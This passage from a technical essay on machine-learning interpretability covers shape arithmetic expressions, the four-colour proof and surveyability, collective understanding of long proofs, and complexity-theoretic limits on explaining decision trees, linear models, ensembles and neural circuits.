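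Their *shape arithmetic expressions* combine ordinary arithmetic with *shape functions*, which are one-input curves that a program fits to the data and a reader studies as plots. Two rules determine which expressions count as transparent:

- A curve applied to a single input is transparent, and so is a curve applied to any transparent expression.
- The sum, difference, product or quotient of two transparent expressions is transparent if they have no inputs in common.

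The ban on shared inputs lets a reader analyse two pieces separately and then combine the results. If one piece ranges from 2 to 3 and the other from 4 to 5, their product can be as low as 8 and as high as 15. This reasoning fails when the pieces share an input. As $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, so does $1-x$, but their product $x(1-x)$ never exceeds a quarter.

Each input therefore appears only once in the formula. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also merge directly nested curves into one and drop constants, since a curve can absorb them. An expression with $n$ inputs then has at most $4n-2$ nodes, or 78 for 20 inputs, while an additive model has $3n-1$, or 59. The 20 inputs need only 19 arithmetic operators, and in the expression tree the paths from any two inputs meet at exactly one of them, so a reader can study how the inputs combine at 19 operators instead of studying 190 pairs of inputs.

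The rules exclude the 13-parameter network from earlier because each of its inputs appears three times. But Kacprzyk and van der Schaar count 86 of 100 equations in a standard physics collection that can be written in the permitted form. A formula may need rewriting first. This one gives the frequency $\omega$ of light from a source approaching at speed $v$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $\omega_0$ the original frequency:

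$$\omega = \frac{1+v/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}\;\omega_0 = s_1\!\left(\frac{v}{c}\right)\omega_0.$$

In the first version, $v$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it is hard to see what happens when $v$ changes. In the second, $s_1$ is a single rising curve. At 60% of the speed of light its value is 2, so the frequency doubles.

Even here, it is easy to make mistakes when reading a plot by eye. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar write that the curve changes from bending downwards to bending upwards at zero, but setting its second derivative to zero puts the change at $-1/2$. The mistake does not affect their argument.

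### Heating ice

Their most convincing example is a model of what happens to $m$ grams of ice at temperature $t_0$ after someone adds $E$ calories of heat. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar simulated 2,000 cases, used half of them to fit the models, and obtained

$$t = s_1\!\left(\frac{E}{m} + s_2(t_0)\right).$$

The curve $s_2$ is almost a straight line, so they replaced it with one to get $t = s_1(E/m + 0.49t_0 + 7.39)$. A reader can then follow $s_1$ from left to right. The temperature rises to 0 °C, stays there while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays there while the water boils away, and rises again once the water is steam. The flat parts are 78.85 and 540.91 calories per gram wide, close to the true heats of melting and boiling, 79.72 and 540.

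Suppose two grams of ice start at −20 °C and receive 100 calories. The number inside $s_1$ is 50 − 9.8 + 7.39, or about 47.6. This falls on the first flat part, which runs from about 7 to 86, so the result is a mixture of ice and water at 0 °C. The weight of 0.49 also makes sense, because ice needs about half a calorie per gram to warm by one degree.

| Model of the heated ice | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
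| Additive | 0.758 |
| Longest formula from symbolic regression (40 nodes) | 0.867 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.875 |
| Shape arithmetic expression (7 nodes) | 0.999 |

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar chose this problem to show where the other methods struggle. The count of seven nodes also understates the model's length, because each curve is a small neural network with about 470 fitted numbers. A fair description length would include those numbers, as it would any definition. But the reader doesn't need them, because a plot shows everything a one-input curve does over the range of the data, which no plot can do for a network with 20 inputs.

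### Do the rules work for larger models?

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar argue that their notion of transparency scales well as inputs are added. People can only reason about a few concepts at once, but under the rules they can study two small pieces, combine what they learn, and treat the result as one piece of something larger. A size limit doesn't handle extra inputs well, because an expression has to grow to include them. A fixed limit eventually rules out every expression that uses all the inputs, while a limit that grows with them allows very large equations to count as interpretable.

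This is a good argument against a fixed size limit, but Kacprzyk and van der Schaar don't test it on readers, and the models they analyse in detail have three inputs. They concede that some curves may be hard to interpret and that following many layers of them may take a lot of mental effort.

How heavy the load can get is clear from two formulas with 20 inputs between 0 and 1. Both use only the rule from earlier, $f(z)=4z(1-z)$, whose curve is a single hump of height 1:

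$$y = f(x_1)+f(x_2)+\dots+f(x_{20})$$

$$y = f(x_{20}\cdot f(x_{19}\cdots f(x_2\cdot f(x_1))\cdots))$$

The rules allow both formulas. Each has 20 inputs, 20 copies of the curve and 19 operators, for a total of 59 nodes. In the sum, raising $x_1$ raises $y$ until $x_1$ reaches a half and lowers it after that. In the nested formula, if all the other inputs are 1, the curve acts on $x_1$ twenty times in a row, so $y$ goes up and down 524,288 times as $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1.

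A reader can understand the hump and multiplication and still not know whether a small increase in $x_1$ will raise or lower $y$. The rules do let the reader work out the exact range of $y$ in 39 steps, given a range for each input. The formula is contrived, and a fitted model would rarely be this bad, but it is a counterexample to the third premise if understanding the whole includes foreseeing how the output will change. It is not a counterexample if understanding the whole only means knowing how the model arrives at its output.

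A model is harder still to understand part by part when its inputs can repeat. Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that any continuous function on a bounded range, including one computed by an ordinary neural network, can be written using only one-input curves and addition. For 20 inputs, this takes at most 861 curves. A person could try to plot each curve, and addition is a simple way to combine them. But each input would appear in 41 places, and Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that such an expression would not necessarily be very transparent.

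### A proof that nobody can read in full

Mathematicians have had a similar argument about very long proofs. It involves three easily confused questions: whether they know a result is true, whether anyone understands why it is true, and whether a group can understand something that no member understands.

The best-known case is the four-colour theorem. By this theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Appel and Haken trace the problem to an 1852 letter from Francis Guthrie to his brother. They solved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

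Their proof assumes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map. It then has two parts:

- Every such map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list.
- Wherever one of these arrangements appears, a mathematician can replace it with something smaller, colour the smaller map with four colours, and turn the result into a four-colouring of the original map.

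The smallest map that needs five colours would therefore need only four. This is a contradiction, so no such map exists. Cook (2026) reports in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that the list had 1,834 arrangements and that a program checked each one.

The second premise of the defence holds here. A reader can understand in a few minutes why these two parts prove the theorem. Each arrangement can be checked independently of the others, but nobody could check them all by hand.

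A proof is *surveyable* if a person can take in and check the whole of it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's proof was not surveyable and that this changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

1. Traditional proofs convince people, can be surveyed, and can be written in a formal language.
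2. The four-colour proof is convincing and could be formalised, but no person could verify its calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the calculations because they trust computers, and that trust rests on experience of how computers behave.
4. The proof therefore relies on something like an experiment, and mathematicians know the theorem partly from experience.

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for seeing a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking every step. They prefer O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between *local* surveyability, which means being able to verify each step, and *global* surveyability, which means being able to grasp that the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is surveyable globally but not locally. Thompson's chess table has nearly the opposite problem, because a player can look up any move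 but can't see what the moves have in common. Lamberov's *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2024) adds a "mesoscopic" kind, in which a person grasps elementary steps in groups. This is closer to how people usually read a long argument.

### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. If a student can't follow a good mathematician's proof, it doesn't become a different kind of proof, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. He thought doubts about errors were doubts about whether the proof is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation had always involved trust based on experience, whether a person or a machine did it. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem is known only partly by deduction, but pointed out that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

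The history of the four-colour theorem supports Prawitz, because it shows that a surveyable proof can mislead its readers for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short but incorrect proof that any mathematician could read. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later, in a case where a region has five neighbours. Heawood was at first reluctant to report it, partly because the method was so elegant.

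People also disagreed about which part of the 1976 proof to doubt. Appel recalled that at one early talk, listeners over 40 wouldn't trust the computer, while those under 40 wouldn't trust 700 pages of hand calculations. In the 1980s a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found an error, but Appel and Haken said it didn't affect the result.

In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks each logical step. Readers no longer had to trust those 700 pages, but they still have to trust Coq. Granville (2023) asks in *Accepted proofs* whether anyone can prove that such a program's results are correct. In practice, people can check the small part of the program that everything else depends on, which is far easier than checking the proof.

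Mathematicians are therefore about as sure of the four-colour theorem as they are of anything of this kind, but it is less clear that anyone understands why it is true. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, called it "not yet fully understood" even after helping to find a simpler proof. Cook wrote in September 2026 that no proof had ever let a person see why four colours are enough.

Length may not be the only reason. Edward Swart argued in 1980 that if the proof of the four-colour theorem explains nothing, then neither does any other proof that works by checking every case, even one short enough to do mentally. That seems right, but someone who has checked three cases may notice what they have in common, whereas nobody can look through 1,834 large calculations for a pattern. A *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy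 claimed that making the proof more intelligible would take more use of computers. It proposed a single program run, with a proof that the theorem is true if the output is yes. This would make the proof easier to trust, but it is hard to see how it would explain why the number of colours is four and not five.

### Can a group understand what no member does?

The classification of finite simple groups is a better candidate for something that a community understands. In mathematics, a *group* describes the symmetries of an object, and finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification is the theorem that every finite simple group belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

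About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s. It runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles. One person reading ten pages every working day would need at least four years to finish it. Checking it would take much longer, and few people, if any, have done so.

Specialists can explain the main strategy and their own parts of the argument. They can use each other's results without rereading the proofs, because a theorem's statement gives its exact assumptions and conclusion. The ban on shared inputs in a shape arithmetic expression has the same effect. In both cases, a reader can treat a finished piece as a unit because it affects the rest only in a known way. Someone in the community ought to be able to explain why any given step is true, even though no one person could explain every step.

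For about two decades, though, nobody could vouch for one of the steps. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case depended on an unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a full treatment of more than 1,200 pages in 2004. Until then, many mathematicians believed that someone else understood that case. People can understand something collectively only if at least one of them understands each part, and people who work on other parts usually can't tell whether anyone does.

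A group's understanding of a proof can also disappear. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a shorter, unified proof, and its authors have worried that the specialists might die before a younger generation learns the argument. The articles would remain in libraries, but a group of mathematicians that can't answer questions about them no longer understands the proof.

Whether this counts as understanding matters less than who needs it. A mathematician who uses the classification only needs to know what it says and that it is true. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model can't wait for a hundred specialists to confer, so their combined understanding is little help unless one of them can answer the doctor's question in time.

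### Game engines and the power of names

Large groups also build software that no member knows completely. This example came up in a dispute on the discussion forum LessWrong after John Wentworth (2022) argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that people are wrong to consider models based on logic or probability more readable than neural networks.

Wentworth's example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The names make the diagram look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. If the names were replaced with random strings, the model would calculate the same things,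 but a reader couldn't tell what it was about. Wentworth says that interpretability means connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world. Labelling something "tree" doesn't establish that connection, so someone has to check it, just as they would for a unit in a neural network.

One reply was that size matters. If a task takes five unlabelled parameters in one kind of model and 5,000 in another, the smaller model is plainly easier to interpret. If the counts are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable, and Wentworth's title is closer to the truth.

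In another reply, a commenter cited the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan (which calculates how light forms an image) and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. The commenter called these large programs far more interpretable than learned neural models, even though they are too complex for any one person to understand.

A long program can be understood part by part. If a ball falls through the floor in a game, a programmer can look for the code that detects collisions, see what it is supposed to do, and test it without reading the code for sound. The names help the programmer find the right place, and the divisions between the parts limit how much they have to read. But programs are readable in this way because people designed them to be. Nobody designs the internal divisions of a neural network, so researchers have to look for them after training.

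Wentworth answered that large human-written programs are uninterpretable too, for the same reasons. Variables come to mean something other than what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. One example is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost in 1999. One program reported the impulse from the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but another read the figures as newton-seconds and so underestimated the impulse by a factor of about 4.5. "Impulse" was the right name for the quantity in both programs. Each team could understand its own part, but the mistake was in how the parts fitted together.

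Such failures don't make large programs uninterpretable. Investigators were able to find the cause of the Orbiter's loss within weeks because the programs had separate parts with stated purposes. But the loss does show that knowing the parts' names isn't enough to understand how the parts combine.

Part of the disagreement was about whether a program has to detect what its name says it detects to count as interpretable. A commenter imagined a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels. It would fail in an autumn forest, but the commenter considered it interpretable because a reader could predict the failure from the rule. Wentworth considered it uninterpretable as a tree detector because the thing it detects isn't trees. They could both be right, since a reader can understand that the program looks for green pixels even though the name "tree detector" is misleading. A reader will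 learn more about the program from the rule alone than from the name alone.

Accurate names can mislead too. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The input recorded asthma correctly, but hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, which lowered their risk. A doctor who concluded from the model that asthma was harmless might withhold the care that had kept them alive. If the input had been named with a meaningless code instead of "asthma", nobody would have drawn that conclusion or noticed that the lower risk was odd. The name lets a doctor question the model, provided the doctor treats it as a claim to check.

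Giving a model's parts good names doesn't make it any shorter, and checking it still takes time. Another participant in the dispute imagined a network of a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. He or she guessed that the descriptions would supply less than one percent of what people still need to understand before trusting such systems with critical decisions. At one minute per description, one person would need more than 8,000 working years to read them all. A thousand people could do it in about eight, but they would then have to work out how their parts fit together.

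## Questions about a readable model that are infeasible to answer

It can be hard to work out how a model's parts combine, even when every part is small and accurately named. Suppose an application form has 100 yes-or-no boxes, and an office approves an application only if it meets 400 conditions. Each condition offers three ways to pass, such as "has savings, or has a guarantor, or has no debts". Logicians write this condition as a *clause*, $(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$, where $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". The whole model is a formula that joins the 400 clauses with "and".

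A person who spends ten seconds on each condition can check one form in a little over an hour, and a computer can do it almost instantly. Finding out whether any form at all could be approved can be much harder. There are $2^{100}$ ways to fill in the boxes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better programs skip most of the possibilities and often find the answer for a formula of this size in less than a second. But nobody knows a method that is quick for every such formula, and most experts believe there isn't one.

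### How computer scientists grade difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the length $n$ of the input. A problem is in *P* if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Trying every way to fill in a form with 100 yes-or-no boxes takes $2^{100}$ checks, and each additional box doubles that number.

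A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the office's formula, the evidence is a form that meets all 400 conditions. An *NP-complete* problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a quick method for it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as these but need not be in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so each claim of infeasibility below assumes that they do, or that a similar conjecture holds.

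Counting the forms that the office would approve is *#P-complete*, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in *#P*, a class of counting problems. Knowing the count also tells us whether it is zero, so counting is at least as hard as the original question.

### Why did the model decide this?

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used these classes to compare models. They imagine a journal that rejects papers by machine and an author who demands a reason. The editor could give one of three kinds of answer:

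- *The smallest change* that would reverse the decision: improve the motivation and delete two formulas.
- *The smallest sufficient reason*, a set of facts that settles the decision whatever the rest of the paper is like: it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points.
- *A count of completions*, which fixes some facts and counts how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance: one in twenty papers that never cite the journal get in.

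A model with three inputs is small enough to work out all three by hand. A lender gives two points for a steady income ($a$), one for savings ($b$) and one for a guarantor ($c$), and approves a loan if

$$2a + b + c \ge 3.$$

An applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor scores three and gets the loan. The smallest change that would reverse the decision is one input, the loss of either the income or the savings. The smallest sufficient reason is the income and savings together, because their three points are enough with or without a guarantor, and neither is enough alone. If we know only that an applicant has an income, there are four possible completions, one for each combination of savings and guarantor, and three of them lead to approval.

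The same rule can be written as a decision tree. Applicants without an income are rejected at once. Those with an income and savings get the loan, and those with an income but no savings get it only if they have a guarantor.

With three inputs, we could answer any of these questions by listing all eight possible applicants, but 60 inputs allow more than $10^{18}$, so a program has to use the model's structure instead.

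In a linear model, a program can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision. For this applicant, income adds two points toward approval and savings add one, while the missing guarantor counts against it. The program finds the smallest change that flips the decision by reversing the inputs in order, starting with the strongest support. It finds the smallest sufficient reason by collecting inputs in the same order until the remaining ones couldn't change the decision, whatever their values.

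This ranking doesn't help with counting, because the count depends on how many combinations of weights reach the threshold. Counting is easy in a tree, where every applicant ends at exactly one leaf. Of the four possible combinations for an applicant with an income, two end at the leaf for savings and one at the leaf for a guarantor, so three are approved. But a tree doesn't generally rank its inputs. A program can quickly check whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason, but finding the smallest such set may mean trying an enormous number of sets.

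Barceló and colleagues' results cover *decision diagrams* (trees whose branches may rejoin, with no input tested twice on any path), linear models that compare a score with a threshold, and multilayer neural networks:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
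| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In a *coNP* problem, every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, one applicant who has the listed facts but gets a different decision proves that those facts are not a sufficient reason. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is thought to be harder. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a network, a program has to search through many sets of facts, and even checking one set is coNP-complete.

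No question is easier to answer for networks than for trees or linear models, which agrees with what most people in the field believe. But the ranking of trees and linear models depends on the question. A linear model would be better for a lender who must give each applicant the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, while a tree would be better for an auditor who wants to know what share of possible applicants with a certain trait would get a loan.

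Although linear models and networks look equally hard in the last row, counting completions in a linear model is hard only when the weights have many digits. Suppose there are 60 inputs worth up to ten points each. The total is between 0 and 600, so a program can add the inputs one at a time and record how many ways there are to reach each total. This takes about 36,000 additions. Completions are therefore also easy to count for scores like CHADS₂, whose small whole numbers make them quick to add up. Barceló and colleagues show that even with long weights, a program can approximate the count for a linear model to any chosen accuracy in a reasonable time, which is impossible for networks under standard assumptions.

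The table also doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because a few layers are enough to make all these questions hard. Using a finer theory, Barceló and colleagues prove that the smallest change is harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with six. The proof depends on another unproved conjecture and assumes a limit on the number of digits in the weights. It doesn't show that every additional layer makes a network harder to explain.

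### Is this a measure of interpretability?

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first kind. This definition concerns how worst-case difficulty grows with model size, whereas people have to understand particular models of fixed size. If a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can run it on all 1,048,576 combinations and answer every question in the table. A question can also be in P but infeasible for a person to answer, because the definition doesn't distinguish a decision tree with a million leaves from a small one.

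The definition also favours very long models, because it measures the work against the length of the model. A table that lists the decision for every possible input is so long that a program can answer all the questions above in a number of steps that grows only as a modest power of the table's length. Such tables would therefore rank above trees for finding the smallest sufficient reason and above linear models for counting. Yet two strong players couldn't make sense of Thompson's chess table, which is a table of this kind.

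A problem can also be hard for a computer without being hard for a person. One example is a formula that encodes the claim that ten pigeons each have one of nine holes and no two pigeons share. It has 90 variables and 415 clauses. Anyone who knows what the clauses mean can see that they can't all be true. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that *resolution*, the kind of reasoning most programs for such formulas rely on, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Someone who saw only the clauses, with meaningless variable names, would probably struggle too.

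Barceló and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say they are studying how well a formal notion of interpretability matches common beliefs about a subjective one, and they don't claim to have found the right notion. They would like a finer analysis of what makes a model hard to interpret in practice, and they accept that their rankings depend on the questions chosen. This is a reasonable reply, but it means the table can't settle whether people find trees or linear models more interpretable.

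Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, defend worst-case analysis more firmly. They argue that researchers know little about which cases come up in practice, so it makes sense to find out what can be solved without further assumptions. They add that experiments suggest real cases are at least as hard as the theory implies. The argument works best for the positive results, since a problem in P is manageable for every model of that kind. A hardness result only shows that no quick method works for all of them. The experiments are also ambiguous, because existing methods could be failing for reasons other than the problem's difficulty.

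Hardness results apply to people too, because a computer could follow any procedure that a person carries out with pencil and paper. If no quick procedure gives the right answer for every model of some kind, no amount of training will give anyone such a procedure. It would therefore be unreasonable to call a model interpretable only if its reader can answer every question about it.

### One decision or all of them

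The lender's applicant wanted to know about a single decision, but a regulator may want to know how the model treats everyone. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares the two cases and defines a *global sufficient reason* as a set of inputs whose values determine the decision for every applicant. In the lender's model, this set has to include all three inputs because each affects the decision for at least one applicant.

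For linear models, explaining every decision is harder than explaining one. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is in P for a single decision but coNP-complete for all decisions at once. The hard part is showing that an input never affects a decision. Suppose a loan needs 100 points, having a guarantor adds one point, and every other input adds an even number. The guarantor could change the decision only if the other inputs added up to exactly 99, which is impossible. It therefore never affects a decision, even though its weight is not zero. If the other weights are a mixture of odd and even numbers, showing this requires checking whether any selection of them adds up to exactly 99. This is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete in general but easy when the weights are small. The difficulty comes from the threshold, since every input with a nonzero weight affects the score itself.

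For trees and networks, by contrast, the smallest global reason is easier to find than the smallest reason for one decision. For trees, the global problem is in P, while the single-decision problem is NP-complete. For networks, the global problem is coNP-complete and the single-decision problem is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Bassan and colleagues explain this by proving that a model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, namely the set of inputs that can change the decision in at least one case. A single decision can have exponentially many such reasons, and a program has to search for the smallest. But the global reason may not help a reader much. For a large tree, it is likely to list nearly all the inputs without showing how the tree uses them.

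### Small models that vote

Many practical systems are *ensembles*, which combine the outputs of several models, often by majority vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) found that keeping the individual models small doesn't make an ensemble easier to explain.

The office's formula shows why. Each of its 400 conditions can be written as a tree with three questions and four leaves that approves a form if it meets that condition. Suppose we add 399 trees that reject every form. A majority is then 400 of the 799 votes, so a form is approved only if it meets all 400 conditions, just as under the formula. Although each tree asks at most three questions, finding out whether any change would get a rejected form approved still requires solving the original problem.

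It can be infeasible to determine whether even two linear models ever approve the same input. If one approves totals of at least 1,000 and the other approves totals of at most 1,000, they both approve only when the total is exactly 1,000. Determining whether any input gives that total is the subset-sum problem again.

Questions about a tree ensemble are easier to answer when it has only a few trees, because a program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while 100 trees with four leaves each give about $10^{60}$, though the total number of leaves is similar. Checking every combination is a manageable way to answer four of the five kinds of question that Bassan and colleagues studied. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree.

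Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This is good advice for someone who will use a program to generate explanations. But a person who wants to read the trees may well prefer shallow ones, and the theory gives no basis for deciding which user matters more.

### Finding a readable formula in the first place

The questions above are hard to answer even when the readable model is given. Symbolic regression has to find the model first, and Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that this is hard too. Their proof is short enough to follow with an example.

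Suppose a formula can use only addition and must fit a single data point, with $x_1=6$, $x_2=9$, $x_3=20$ and $y=44$. The formula $x_1+x_2+x_2+x_3$ fits exactly. If $y$ is 43 instead, no formula fits, because no combination of sixes, nines and twenties adds up to 43. Deciding whether given numbers, with repeats allowed, can add up to a target is a version of the subset-sum problem and is NP-complete. A quick method that always found the best-fitting formula would also solve this problem quickly, so symbolic regression is NP-hard. Virgolin and Pissis show that it remains NP-hard when formulas may include arbitrary constants, by adding a second data point that forces the constant to be zero.

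The proof is less relevant to interpretable formulas than one might expect, because Virgolin and Pissis deliberately leave out any penalty for length. If the formula could also use multiplication, a long enough polynomial would pass through every data point, and a computer could find it quickly by a standard method. Everyday symbolic regression is difficult because the formula must be short, and this proof doesn't cover that requirement. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) raises a different objection, that sums are too simple to represent expressions such as $\sin(x^2+2x^3)$, and offers another proof that includes such expressions.

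There is clearer practical evidence that exhaustive search becomes infeasible as formulas get longer. According to *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025), generating and testing every formula with up to ten nodes takes about 200 hours of processor time. The work grows so fast that even much more computing power would raise this limit by only about one node. Newton's law of gravitation has eight or nine nodes, so the search would include it. The longest formula in a standard collection of physics equations has 40 nodes, the same as the small network written out at the start. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) calculates that even if the shape of that formula's tree is known, there are about $1.4\times10^{32}$ ways to fill it in with operators and variables.

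Other programs don't try every formula. AI Feynman, for example, looks for symmetries in the data that let it split a problem into smaller ones. But *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation-finding programs, reports that all known methods recover the true formula less often as it gets longer. Checking how well a given formula fits, by contrast, is easy, because a computer only has to evaluate it at each data point.

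### Finding a circuit inside a network

A researcher may search a trained network for a *circuit*, a subset of its units that produces the same output without the rest. A small circuit would be a much shorter account of what the network does. Many researchers hope that networks will be easier to analyze than brains, because every weight is visible and anyone can switch off a unit and see what happens.

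Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, show that even with full access to a network, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces its output is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to work for one input or for all of them. One of their proofs starts from another hard problem, deciding whether a graph, such as a social network, contains a group of $k$ people who all know each other. They turn any such graph into a four-layer neural network with one unit for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. A graph with 100 people and 1,000 such pairs becomes a network of 1,102 units, which has a circuit of 57 units exactly when ten of the people all know each other. A fast method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find such groups quickly.

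The 2025 study extends this to many other kinds of circuit. Deciding whether a circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for all inputs. The problem remains hard even when the network's depth is limited, and no fast method is guaranteed to get close to the smallest size.

Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier goal, which they call a *quasi-minimal* circuit. It reproduces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal is known to change that output. To find one, a program can list the units in any order and remove them from the front. The full network reproduces the output and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more unit must change the output. The program can find such a point among a million units in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

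The remaining circuit may still contain many units that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods, which remove components one at a time when the output hardly changes, find circuits of roughly this kind. That would explain why the circuits are often larger than necessary, and why they can match the network on the inputs researchers tested but not on others.

### What the results leave open

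An NP-complete question about a particular model may still be quick to answer. Programs that solve logical formulas work well on many practical problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate the search for a circuit that is right on one input into such a formula. The same approach isn't efficient for finding circuits that have to be right on every input, because that problem belongs to a harder class.

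Researchers can also ask narrower questions. For example, if they suspect that a network has backup units, they can ask whether its output on a given input would stay the same if any few units in a certain group were removed. A program can check this when the group is small, even if the network is large, because it only has to try the possible removals within that group. In a related approach, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automated methods for finding circuits with provable guarantees.

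Trained networks might also have a regular structure that makes them easier to analyse than the networks in the proofs, which were built to be difficult. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible in principle but think the evidence so far is against it. If such a structure exists, someone will have to describe it before a method can rely on it.

People who are still choosing a model can decide in advance which questions they will need to answer. For example, a hospital that expects to ask how often patients with a certain condition would be flagged could use small whole-number weights, so that a computer can count the cases exactly. It would have to check separately whether its doctors understand the score.

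## What simplicity costs in accuracy

When a hospital replaces a complicated model with a short score, the score may predict worse than the model did or lead to different decisions. Either can happen without the other, although people often treat them as one problem.

Suppose the model and the score are each right about 90 of 100 patients, but make their ten mistakes on different patients, so they disagree about 20. If the hospital replaces the model with the score, it loses no accuracy. If it keeps using the model and offers the score as an explanation, the explanation is wrong about the model's decision for one patient in five. An explanation could also match the model on all 100 patients, including the ten that the model gets wrong.

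A simple model may be less accurate on the data, and when it is used to explain another model, it may also fail to match that model's predictions. The difference between these two losses shrinks when the simple model and the one it explains are both very accurate. If each is wrong on about 1% of yes-or-no cases, they can disagree on at most about 2%.

### Too few short descriptions

Counting alone sets a limit on how faithful short explanations can be. Five yes-or-no inputs have $2^5 = 32$ combinations, and a yes-or-no function gives an answer for each, so there are $2^{32}$ such functions, or about 4.3 billion. A description of at most 20 bits is a string of zeros and ones, and the number of these strings is

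$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{20} = 2^{21} - 1,$$

or about 2.1 million. Each string describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2,048 has an exact description this short. Changing the language doesn't help, because it only changes which functions get the short descriptions.

An explanation doesn't have to be exact, though. If each description may be wrong on up to one of the 32 input combinations, it covers 33 functions, and all the descriptions together cover at most 1.6% of the possible functions. Allowing two mistakes raises that limit to 26%, and with three the count no longer gives a limit below 100%. Allowing mistakes helps much less when there are more inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and even if descriptions can have 100 bits and be wrong on a tenth of those combinations, they cover fewer than one function in $2^{400}$.

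*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a model $f$ as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. It also measures complexity by length, in this case the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that if $g$ is simpler than $f$ by more than a constant number of bits, the two must differ on at least one input (the *complexity gap theorem*). If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ would be no more complex than $g$.

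The theorem would hold even if a short explanation were wrong on only one input in a billion. Rao shows that for nearly all yes-or-no functions of $n$ inputs, any explanation below a certain length is wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations.

Rao sets that length at almost $2^n$ bits, about as long as a table of all the answers, but this is too high. A table that listed the right answers for 60% of the combinations, and gave the more common of the remaining answers for the rest, would be wrong on at most 20% of all combinations. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full table. With 30 inputs, that is still more than 190 million bits, so the theorem covers anything a person could read.

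### Functions that aren't random

One could object that nobody needs to explain a random function. People fit models to data because they expect the data to have some structure.

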